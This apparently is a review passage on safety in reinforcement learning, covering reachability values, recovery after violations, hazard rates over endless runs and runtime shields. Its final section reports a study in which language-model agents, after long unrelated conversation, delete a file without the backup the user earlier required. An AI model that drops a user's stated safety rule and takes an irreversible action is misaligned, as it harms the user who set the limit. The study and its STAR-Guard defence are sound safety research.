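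Sun and colleagues' low termination reward removes this incentive when violations end the episode. For the lost robot, $r_e$ would have to be below -100. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, and note that a designer can ensure this by adding a constant if the rewards have a lower bound. Safety Gymnasium has both positive and negative rewards, so Milosevic and colleagues added 0.1 to each. This helps only where it makes the agent's expected future return positive.

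Adding a constant can cause a new problem in tasks that end when the agent succeeds. If the designer adds 2 points per step, the delivery robot earns 1 point for every step of driving around. With $\gamma = 0.99$, driving around forever is worth 100 points, more than a delivery worth 50. The designer can avoid this by continuing to add the 2 points per step after the delivery. Every policy without violations then gains the same 200 points, and a faster delivery still earns a higher return.

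## Acting well after a violation has occurred

Suppose the delivery robot has skidded on a wet floor and is now pressed against a glass cabinet. It can push on, back away or switch itself off. A robot that has fallen down a stairwell has no such choice, because its episode is over. If the robot is still sliding towards the cabinet and can't stop in time, it will commit a violation, but it can still affect how bad that violation is.

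### States with no safe way forward

The feasible set contains the states from which some policy can avoid violations now and at every later step. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes it from the safe set, which contains every state that isn't in violation now. The sliding robot is in the safe set but outside the feasible set. The robot pressed against the cabinet is outside both, though it can return to both by backing away. The paper defines a separate feasible set for each policy, so a state can be outside one policy's set because that policy leads to a violation, even if a better policy could keep the robot safe.

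In a deterministic environment, every action taken outside the feasible set has an any-violation probability of 1. An agent trained only to minimise this probability then has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it may push harder against the cabinet instead of backing away.

Discounting breaks some of these ties, but only by giving later violations less weight. The sliding robot would therefore hit the cabinet at full speed in five steps rather than steer gently into a nearby wall in two.

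### Carrying the worst moment forward

Control theorists have a measure that still ranks actions when a violation is unavoidable. It is a reachability value, which records the worst safety margin along a trajectory instead of adding up costs. Let $h(s)$ be the margin in state $s$, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is in violation. In a system without randomness, the best achievable value satisfies

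$$V_h(s) = \min\Big(h(s),\; \max_a V_h(s')\Big),$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The maximum picks the best action, and the minimum keeps whichever is worse, the margin now or the worst margin to come.

Suppose a rule tells the robot to stay outside a line on the floor around the cabinet, and $h$ is its distance from the line in centimetres. The robot passes through up to four states:

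| State | Margin $h$ | Possible next states | Value $V_h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: approaching | 30 | B or D | 20 |
| B: sliding | 10 | C | -5 |
| C: over the line | -5 | C or D | -5 |
| D: parked | 20 | D | 20 |

The robot stays in D forever, so its worst margin there is 20. In C, the better next state is D, but the present margin is $-5$, so the value is $\min(-5, 20) = -5$. B leads only to C, so its value is $\min(10, -5) = -5$. From A the robot can avoid the slide by going straight to D, so A has a value of $\min(30, 20) = 20$. The feasible set contains the states with a value of at least 0, here A and D.

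If the robot could also steer while sliding and cross the line by only 2 cm, B would be worth $-2$ instead of $-5$. Steering therefore has the higher value, even though both options break the rule. *FAITH* (2026) uses this measure in its objective with the sign reversed and calls it "peak harm". The agent maximises return subject to safety inside the feasible set and minimises peak harm outside it.

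But the value doesn't depend on how often violations occur or how long they last. In C, staying put and leaving for D are both worth $-5$, because the robot has already been 5 cm over the line and can't undo that. It could stay there for a hundred steps, or cross the line repeatedly, without lowering the value.

Adding up the distance over the line at each step would penalize the agent more for staying there. At 5 cm over, leaving after one step would give a total of 5 cm, and staying for a hundred steps would give 500 cm. But the sum would also treat ten steps at 5 cm over as worse than one step at 40 cm over, even if only the deeper crossing breaks the glass.

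Reachability values also share a problem with undiscounted risk: their equation can have many solutions, such as any number up to 20 in D. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe the usual remedy, a discounted version from 2019. For a fixed policy and with the sign convention used here, it is

$$V_h(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\big(h(s),\, V_h(s')\big).$$

This has a single solution, but its sign can be wrong. For a policy that always drives from A to B and then from C to D, with $\gamma = 0.9$, C is still worth $-5$, B $-3.5$ and A $-0.15$. A state just before A with a margin of 30 would be worth $+2.9$, which marks it as safe even though the robot is three steps from crossing the line. The error shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

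### Two objectives, depending on where the agent is

In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) present RESPO, a method that combines reachability with summed costs. They were responding to an earlier method, RCRL, which minimises the worst future violation when the agent is outside the feasible set. They object that RCRL does not guarantee that the agent will return to the feasible set, even when it can. RCRL also gives a weak training signal, because an improvement that leaves the worst moment unchanged has no effect on the value.

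RESPO estimates the any-violation probability with a slightly different form of the earlier recursion, but uses the estimate in a new way. Without randomness, the probability under the safest policy is 0 inside the feasible set and 1 outside it. Inside the set, the agent maximises its return subject to zero future cost. Outside it, the agent ignores reward and minimises its discounted total cost $V_c$, which reflects both the number and severity of violations.

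With random dynamics, a state can be partly feasible, so RESPO mixes the two objectives. If $p$ is the estimated likelihood of a violation under the safest policy and $\lambda$ is the usual Lagrangian price, the agent minimises

$$(1-p)\,\big(-V + \lambda V_c\big) + p\,V_c.$$

For example, with $p = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 5$, reward has a weight of 0.8 and cost a weight of 4.2. When the robot is touching the cabinet, $p$ is 1 and reward has no weight. Once the robot has backed away to a state from which it can stay safe, $p$ is 0 and reward has its full weight again. The agent doesn't need a violation flag for this, and later violations still add to its cost.

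The estimate $p$ has to describe the safest policy, which the agent doesn't have at the start of training. If $p$ described the current policy, an agent with an unsafe policy would treat violations as unavoidable in most states and stop pursuing reward there. Ganai and colleagues therefore update $p$ more slowly than the policy, and the multiplier $\lambda$ more slowly still. When they updated $p$ faster or slower than this, the agent became too cautious and earned little reward.

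Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on simulated robots in Safety Gym and two other suites. It generally earned the highest reward of the safety methods with few or no violations. On a task where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. In a separate test, they kept RESPO's likelihood estimate but replaced the summed cost with the worst-moment value, and total costs became very high. A Lagrangian method with a cost limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

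These results support summing costs, but they don't show how well the agents recovered, because a low total cost can come from either avoiding violations or ending them quickly.

### A way back, whatever it costs

Ganai and colleagues prove that RESPO's optimal policy returns to the feasible set whenever some policy can reach it in finitely many steps, and that it does so with the lowest possible discounted total cost. The proof applies to systems without randomness when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

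Suppose the robot is stuck under a shelf and does 1 unit of damage at every step. It can get out only by knocking over a lamp, which does 20 units of damage on the next step and none afterwards. The total discounted damage is $1/(1-\gamma)$ if it stays forever and $1 + 20\gamma$ if it leaves. With $\gamma = 0.9$ these are 10 and 19, so the robot stays. With $\gamma = 0.99$ they are 100 and 20.8, so it leaves. It leaves only when $\gamma$ is above 0.95.

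An agent that minimised peak harm would never leave, whatever the discount factor, because the peak harm is 1 unit if it stays and 20 if it leaves. Ganai and colleagues had this situation in mind when they criticised RCRL. Whether staying is a mistake depends on what the lamp is worth and whether anybody is coming to help.

The guarantee does not limit the damage done along the way. If the only way out did 1,000 units of damage, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9995$ would still take it, because the discounted damage from scratching forever would be 2,000. A designer who cannot accept 1,000 units of damage has to forbid that route separately, and the agent may then have to stay where it is.

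The guarantee also applies to the ideal policy for a known problem. For the learning algorithm, Ganai and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy in finite environments, under assumptions about learning rates and smoothness. With random dynamics, a robot may have no state with exactly zero risk, so there may be no feasible set for it to return to.

### Earlier warnings on humanoid robots

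An agent can start to recover only once it detects that something is wrong. With the discounted equation, each update carries information about a fall back by one step, so the information takes many updates to reach a state 50 steps before the fall, and it passes through 50 estimates that may each be wrong.

λ-reachability looks further ahead in each update. It picks a random number of steps $n$, averaging $1/(1-\lambda)$, and takes the worst margin observed over those steps. It also includes the current estimate for the state at the end, but only with probability $\delta^n$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the average look-ahead is 100 steps. The update is a contraction for any $\delta$ below 1, so the designer can bring $\lambda$ close to 1 for accuracy without losing a single stable solution. For lower values of $\lambda$, the result can still understate the danger.

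Chen, Li and colleagues tested this method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, with balance and collision avoidance as the safety requirements. The table compares it with the discounted one-step method. The first measure is how long before a violation each method gave a warning, as a share of the longest possible warning time. The second is the share of states leading to a violation that each method classed as safe.

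| Task | Warning time: λ-reachability, one-step | Missed states: λ-reachability, one-step |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, flat ground | 99.98%, 22.05% | 0.21%, 49.31% |
| Simulated, slopes and stairs | 97.92%, 21.94% | 6.49%, 59.68% |
| Simulated, moving obstacles | 99.40%, 22.61% | 6.12%, 60.47% |
| Real robot, pushes | 80.91%, 62.07% | 20.31%, 45.21% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 73.59%, 13.52% | 30.54%, 72.20% |

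A monitor that always sounded the alarm would score perfectly on both measures. The errors in the predicted margins are better evidence that λ-reachability did more than this. On simulated flat ground, its mean squared error was 0.09, compared with 1.04 for the one-step method. On the real robot, it missed 20% to 31% of the dangerous states. For pushes, a shorter look-ahead with $\lambda = 0.5$ worked slightly better, possibly because noisy sensors make distant events hard to predict.

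The method evaluates a fixed policy and doesn't derive one for recovering. A warning means that this policy is heading for a violation, though a better one might still avoid it. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) adds a recovery method for a robot arm that learned to grasp objects by imitation. A network estimates the worst future margin for each state and action. If the arm's proposed action has a value near or below zero, the system adjusts the action in the direction that raises the value fastest.

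That direction is useful only if the network's output rises towards safe actions, and an ordinary network's output may be flat in unfamiliar situations. Ahmed and Begum therefore train the network so that its output peaks at actions from successful runs and falls away around them. They used about 500 simulated runs per task, about 40% of which failed. They report that the arm then succeeded consistently under disturbances that made the original policies fail. They present the correction as a heuristic without a formal guarantee, because they have no model of how the arm and the objects move.

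### Returning to a region already known to be safe

If a designer does have an accurate model, the agent can aim for a specific safe region instead of the whole feasible set. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small base set in which a simple controller can provably keep the system. They then train a backup policy to reach it using a safe-arrival value, which is $\beta^N$ if the system gets there in $N$ steps without a violation and 0 if it doesn't. With $\beta = 0.99$, arriving in 10 steps is worth 0.90 and arriving in 50 is worth 0.61. The recursion is

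$$Q(s,a) = b(s) + \beta\,c(s)\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $b$ is 1 inside the base set, and $c$ is 1 in states that are neither in the base set nor in violation.

During the task, a filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and allows the agent to take only actions after which the backup can still return safely. The backup policy doesn't need to be proven safe, because the filter checks where it would take the system. The agent never commits a violation if the system is deterministic, the model is correct, and the backup can return in time from the starting state.

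In one simulated task, a vehicle had to follow a path that left its permitted lane. With a learned backup, the system was safe in all 10,000 test episodes and had an average sideways error of 0.53 metres, compared with 0.97 metres with a hand-designed backup. In another simulated task, a quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop that went above a 3-metre ceiling. All test episodes were again safe, and the learned backup could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Close to the ceiling, these figures fell to 69.3% and 35.5%.

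The safe-arrival value cannot be used to choose between actions after a violation. In a forbidden state, $b$ and $c$ are both 0, so every action has a value of 0. The value is defined as if the violation ended the episode, which suits a filter meant to prevent violations altogether. If a gust of wind pushed the quadrotor above the ceiling limit, coming back down would have the same value as staying there.

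A designer could also set $c$ to 1 in forbidden states, so that the value rewarded reaching the base set from anywhere. The agent would then have a reason to return after a violation, but it would also choose a harmful short route over a harmless long one. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a cost for violations along the way, which would be something like RESPO's summed cost.

### An emergency controller

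*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) splits the agent's decision between an emergency controller designed to keep the system safe and a regular controller designed to do the task efficiently.

The emergency controller maximises the rate at which the chance of still being safe holds up over time:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\log \Pr(\text{no violation in the first } n \text{ steps}).$$

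This is $\log 0.99$ if the hazard is always 1%, and 0 if the system never commits a violation. The protective controller is designed for the worst action the regular controller could take, so its protection doesn't depend on cooperation. The regular controller then minimises its average cost as if the system were certain to stay safe, using transition probabilities that favour states with good long-term survival.

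Lin and colleagues compared their method with RESPO and RCRL in two small environments, a five-by-five grid with three dangerous cells and a simplified car task with 169 safe states. They trained each method with 100 random seeds. Their method had a violation probability of exactly zero, while they describe the probabilities for RESPO and RCRL as high. It also reached the goal more often than the other two.

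This is an advantage on these tasks, but we can learn little from it about recovery. Each test run ended at the first violation, so RESPO could not use its objective for states in violation. Lin and colleagues' emergency controller has no useful values in those states either, because the algorithm sets them all to 0.

The environments also make safety unusually easy to achieve. All the methods could choose an emergency action called Shield, which keeps the agent where it is whenever its next move would be unsafe. An agent that always chose Shield would never commit a violation, and in the grid its only disadvantage would be moving in the intended direction 60% of the time instead of 70%. The comparison therefore shows which algorithms learned to use a guaranteed protection, but not how they would cope if staying in place were dangerous, as it is for a robot that is already sliding.

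### Stopping or recovering

A designer can avoid most of these difficulties by stopping the agent after its first violation. If the stopped agent does no further harm, $N$ can't exceed 1 and the risk is an ordinary value function again. Resetting a simulator takes no human effort. In a building, somebody has to fetch and inspect the robot, but that may take less work than training it to recover safely from every kind of accident.

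A violation is also evidence that something is wrong with the robot. Suppose there is a 2% chance that its steering is faulty. With faulty steering it scrapes half the doorframes it passes, and with sound steering it scrapes 2% of them. Before any scrape, the chance of scraping the next doorframe is $0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.02$, or about 3%. After one scrape, the chance that the steering is faulty rises to

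$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.02} \approx 0.34,$$

and the chance of scraping the next doorframe rises to about 18%. A recovery policy that assumes sound steering would still put it at 2%. Stopping doesn't rely on that assumption, provided the brakes work.

Stopping after a violation can itself be dangerous. A humanoid that freezes in mid-stride falls over, and a quadrotor that cuts its motors stays below its height limit but crashes. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a worse accident than the one that made it stop. In Yun and colleagues' lane task, the base set is a region of steady driving at about 5 metres per second, so "safe" there means staying in the lane and moving.

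Some violations also continue even if the agent stops acting. If a household robot has left a tap running, switching the robot off doesn't stop the water. An agent that controls a patient's medication can't avoid making treatment decisions after an overdose, because giving nothing is also a decision about the dose, and the patient may need an antidote.

A designer can assess stopping like any other policy, by estimating the worst margin and the total cost that would follow if the agent stopped in each state. Where stopping is safe, few other policies do better. Elsewhere, the agent can use a recovery policy to reach a state where it can safely stop and wait for a person. Unlike the backup policies in Recovery RL and RECREG, which are meant to prevent violations, this policy has to work after a violation, so some of its training episodes must continue past the first one.

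## Risk over long runs with no natural end

A delivery robot that recharges itself can work in the same building for years. Nobody resets it, and scraping a wall doesn't stop it. Even a very careful robot will almost certainly scrape a wall eventually, unless its chance of scraping one at each step keeps falling.

Write $h_k$ for the hazard at step $k$, the probability of a violation there if none has occurred so far. The probability of $n$ steps without a violation is

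$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} (1 - h_k).$$

The steps don't have to be independent, because each hazard is the probability of a violation given that none has occurred before. With a constant hazard of 0.0001, the robot has a $0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$ chance of completing 10,000 steps without a violation, and therefore about a 0.63 chance of at least one.

| Steps | Chance of a violation at a hazard of 0.0001 | Constant hazard that keeps the chance at 5% |
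|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1 in 1,950 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 19,500 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1 in 195,000 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 1.95 million |

Even if the hazard falls at every step, the chance of never having a violation may still be zero. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of $n$ steps without a violation is $1/(n+1)$, which goes to 0. If they fall faster, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance never drops below 1/2.

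For fixed hazards below 1, the robot has a positive chance of staying safe forever exactly when the sum of the hazards is finite. Since $1 - x \le e^{-x}$, the chance of $n$ clean steps is at most $e^{-(h_1 + \dots + h_n)}$, which goes to 0 if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some step add up to less than 1/2, so the robot has a positive chance of getting through that step safely and then a better than even chance of staying safe afterwards.

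The hazard measured across many robots can fall even if no robot is getting safer. Suppose half of a company's robots have a constant hazard of 0.0001 and the other half never scrape anything. Among robots with a clean record, the hazard starts at 0.00005 and falls towards 0, because the riskier robots gradually leave this group.

### When a fixed limit runs out

Suppose a designer limits the probability of any violation to 5% over the robot's whole working life. At a hazard of 0.0001 per step, the robot reaches that limit after 512 steps. It then has to park permanently, unless it has already scraped a wall, because further scrapes don't count toward the limit. Only the robots that had already committed a violation, about 5% of them, would still be working.

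The same problem arises in planning under partial observation. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) point out that the probability of a safe trajectory decays as the planner looks further ahead. A fixed chance constraint therefore becomes harder, and eventually impossible, to meet unless the designer adjusts the threshold.

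Zhitnikov and Indelman instead propose a threshold for each step. After each observation, the agent's belief that it is in a safe state must have at least a set probability. The designer also chooses what share of the possible observation sequences must meet this condition at every step. Suppose the next observation has three equally likely values, which would leave the agent with a 0.1, 1 and 1 probability of being safe. The average is 0.7, so a chance constraint that requires 0.7 accepts the action. Zhitnikov and Indelman's constraint, in its strictest form, where every sequence must meet the condition, rejects the action because the first value would leave the probability at only 0.1.

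Their constraint uses the agent's ordinary belief, which includes the possibility that it has already committed a violation, so the agent still has to be careful after a violation. But the constraint works over long horizons only because it doesn't limit the total risk. If the agent has an independent 5% chance of being in violation at every step, it meets a safety threshold of 0.95 each time but has a 99.4% chance of at least one violation in 100 steps.

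### Limits on how often violations happen

An endless run also makes the usual measures less useful for comparing policies. If one robot has a constant hazard of 0.0001 and another has 0.01, both will eventually commit a violation with probability 1. If each robot keeps running at its own hazard after a violation, both also have an infinite expected number of violations. The designer has to compare their violation rates instead.

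The simplest way to limit risk over a long run is to cap the probability of a violation at each step, but the number of violations this allows per hour depends on how long a step is. If a robot chooses an action 10 times a second, a probability of 0.0001 per step allows an average of 3.6 violations an hour. At 100 actions a second, the same cap allows 36.

A limit per hour removes this dependence, but the designer still has to decide which hours count. If time spent parked counts, a robot that is idle 90% of the time can scrape ten times as often while driving as one that never parks. Limiting scrapes per hour of driving avoids this. A limit of one scrape per calendar week allows one late on Sunday and another early on Monday. Applying the limit to any seven consecutive days prevents that, but the agent then needs to remember when its recent violations happened.

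Limiting violations per unit of time doesn't stop a rare violation from becoming likely over a long run. A robot that averages one independent violation per 1,000 hours has a 99.995% chance of at least one in 10,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would average one violation per hour.

The designer could instead limit the long-run average,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} v_t\Big] \le d.$$

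A limit on the long-run average rate of violations does not protect any finite period. A robot that scrapes a wall on each of its first million steps and never again has a long-run average of 0, as does a software agent that leaks a customer's records once.

### Averaging the risk of each step

A long-run average can give more weight to the worst steps. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) studies how an agent that never stops learning can apply such a weighting. A risk measure assigns a number to an uncertain outcome, and usually captures more than the outcome's mean. Rojas and Lee require that the agent can calculate the measure from a finite memory, and that new observations can keep changing the agent's assessment and behaviour.

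A risk measure for the total reward up to a fixed step fails the second requirement, because it ignores everything after that step. If the step is infinitely far away, the agent needs an infinite memory. Rojas and Lee also reject nested measures, which calculate the risk at each step from the risk at the next. They argue that such measures require time consistency, which prevents new observations from changing which outcome the agent considers riskier.

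The argument against nested measures seems too strong. Time consistency normally means that if one outcome will look less risky than another whatever the agent observes next, it must also look less risky now. The agent can still change its ranking of the two after a particular observation.

Their alternative is an ergodic risk measure, which the agent can calculate accurately from a finite recent period and which doesn't enforce time consistency. For an agent with reward $R_t$ at step $t$, they propose the long-run average

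$$\bar\rho = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \rho(R_t),$$

where $\rho$ measures the risk of a single step. It could be conditional Value-at-Risk, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes.

Suppose one robot does 1 unit of damage on 1% of its steps, and another does 100 units on 0.01% of its steps. Both average 0.01 units per step, but over the worst 0.1% of steps, the first averages 1 unit and the second 10. If every violation counts equally, this second average adds no information beyond the violation rate. It also ignores the order of steps, so 50 consecutive steps stuck against a wall count the same as 50 separate brushes.

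Rojas and Lee tested the idea on a small task where an agent chooses between two states with different reward distributions. When they changed the agent from risk-neutral to risk-averse, it switched to the state with better worst-case rewards. In another version, it also adapted when they changed the reward distributions. These tests show that an agent can optimise the measure as conditions change, but they don't involve safety violations.

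Rojas and Lee assume that an agent can reach every state from every other state, so that it can learn the best policy. This excludes falls that end the run, as well as violations that cannot be undone but let the run continue, such as breaking a vase. Their framework allows the agent to move permanently to a new environment, but the time step determines when this happens, not the agent's actions.

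### Agents that must keep exploring

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object to assuming that an agent can always get back to where it was, because such an agent can recover from every mistake. They drop the assumption and ask what happens to an agent that must learn to do well in an unknown environment that never resets. The agent can't rule out in advance any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

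They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. Even an agent stuck in a trap satisfies this definition if no policy could do better from inside the trap.

The result also needs the No Heaven assumption, which is that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

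Suppose the robot drives down a steep ramp ten times and then never again. Some possible environment matches the real one so far but gives maximal reward forever after an eleventh attempt. If the robot never tries again, it never approaches the best achievable reward in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of attempts. Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan of finite length infinitely often, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

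If each attempt has at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to 0 as $n$ grows. Therefore, with probability 1, either the robot is destroyed or its destruction becomes "inaccessible", meaning that there is no recurring situation in which some plan has at least a fixed chance of destroying the robot. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second case incapacitated. They prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

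"Incapacitated" can be misleading here, because a robot could meet the definition if somebody had fenced off every stairwell and removed every other danger. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would normally have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

The theorem covers any event, not only destruction. If wall scrapes remain accessible, the robot will eventually scrape a wall, and because it survives and keeps exploring, the same reasoning applies to the next scrape. It will therefore scrape walls infinitely often, whereas a fatal fall would end its exploration.

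A learning agent need not destroy itself if it gives up asymptotic optimality. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always earns 0.5, while another earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, if that time ever comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After the action fails at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that it will never pay off. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent sensibly stops trying it.

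They also propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when the expected information gain is higher. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of handing over control goes to 0. Its safety depends on the mentor avoiding dangerous actions during exploration, and its policy may end up far from the best one if the mentor never demonstrates better actions.

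### Dividing a budget between steps

A designer who knows how long a run will last can set a budget for the whole run and turn it into a limit at each step. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, does this with a shield called CPSS. If the budget is $B$, the run lasts $T$ steps and the cost before step $t$ is $C_t$, the next action may cost at most

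$$\tau_t = g_t\,\frac{B - C_t}{T - t}.$$

The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and falls in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the agent proposes an action whose cost exceeds $\tau_t$, the shield replaces it with a safer one.

With a budget of 10 over 1,000 steps and $g_t = 1$, the first action may incur a cost of at most 0.01. If the agent incurs no cost for 500 steps, the limit rises to 0.02. An agent that obeys the limit never uses more than an equal share of the remaining budget, so the share for each later step can't shrink. Tomashevskiy describes the limit as tightening as the agent uses its budget, but it tightens only if $g_t$ falls, an action incurs more cost than predicted, or no replacement action has a low enough cost.

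The method needs costs that vary by degree, such as the danger of driving close to another vehicle. If each wall scrape costs 1 and the budget is 3, the limit starts at 0.003, so any scrape exceeds it. Scrapes are allowed only in the last few steps, when the unspent budget is larger than the number of steps left.

If the shield predicts costs correctly and always has a replacement action that fits the remaining budget, the total cost can't exceed the budget, because the shield only allows actions whose cost is within what remains. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) also turns a remaining budget into per-step limits, and warns that its safety arguments depend on similar conditions.

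Tomashevskiy tested the shield on simulated merging, highway driving, intersections and a racetrack, with four levels of change in traffic. Adding the shield to the driving policy reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The comparison didn't include a shield with a fixed limit, so the results don't show whether the changing limit works better. Tomashevskiy also acknowledges that the tests used few random seeds. If the rate is the chance of a collision per episode, a shielded car still has a 50% chance of at least one collision in 100 episodes.

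For a run with no end, $T$ is infinite and the limit is 0. The designer can renew the budget every day, but the budget then becomes a limit per unit of time, and total cost can again grow forever.

### Language-model agents that overlook an earlier rule

Software agents built on language models can also work for long periods, doing one task after another in the same conversation. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* tests whether they still follow a safety rule that the user stated much earlier. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to back up a file before deleting it. After 84 messages about unrelated subjects such as Japanese literature, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file, without mentioning the backup.

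The researchers built 103 scenarios involving files, email, finance and other work. They ran each scenario with a short and a long history, and with and without repeating the rule when the task resumed. The long histories contained about 6,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless conversation. They tested seven models and repeated every condition five times. The table shows how often GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed the task unsafely.

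| History | Rule repeated | Rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long | 1.0% | 12.4% |

A GHOST event is a pair of runs with long histories in which the agent completes the task safely when the user repeats the rule but unsafely when the user doesn't. The rate of these events was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%) and ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% across the seven models.

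A run still counts as unsafe even if the agent later recovers the file. This rule works well for a single task, but over thousands of tasks nearly every run could be labeled unsafe. The number of violations per task would then be more informative.

These rates are measured, but the paper's claim that violations become almost certain over time is a theorem that depends on an assumption. If an agent that has been safe so far has at least probability $\varepsilon$ of a violation at each opportunity, the chance of a violation within $n$ opportunities is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.124$, this gives a lower bound of about 93% after 20 tasks.

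The experiment doesn't show this would happen, because each run tested only one resumed task. A user might repeat the rule or start a new conversation, which could lower the hazard. Tasks also differ. If GPT-5.5 always broke the rule in 12.4% of scenarios and never broke it in the rest, an agent that kept doing one of the safe tasks would never break it. The researchers present their theorem as a sufficient condition, and note that hazards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on leave a positive chance of permanent safety, which works out at about 29%.

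The paper also assumes that if longer histories raise the hazard, they do so because the additional text draws the model's attention away from the rule. The experiment only compares short histories with ones of about 6,000 tokens, and doesn't measure attention.

To reduce the hazard, the researchers built STAR-Guard, which stores the user's safety rules, adds the relevant ones to a resumed request, and checks each proposed action before the agent can carry it out. In 515 runs with long histories and no repeated rule, GPT-5.5 with STAR-Guard completed no tasks unsafely, and its rate of safe completion rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. For the smallest Qwen model, the rate of unsafe completion fell from 31.1% to 1.9%.

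Even if the 515 runs were independent, zero violations would be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.6% per run. At that rate, an agent would have about a 44% chance of at least one violation in 100 tasks. The runs repeat the same 103 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than independent runs would be.
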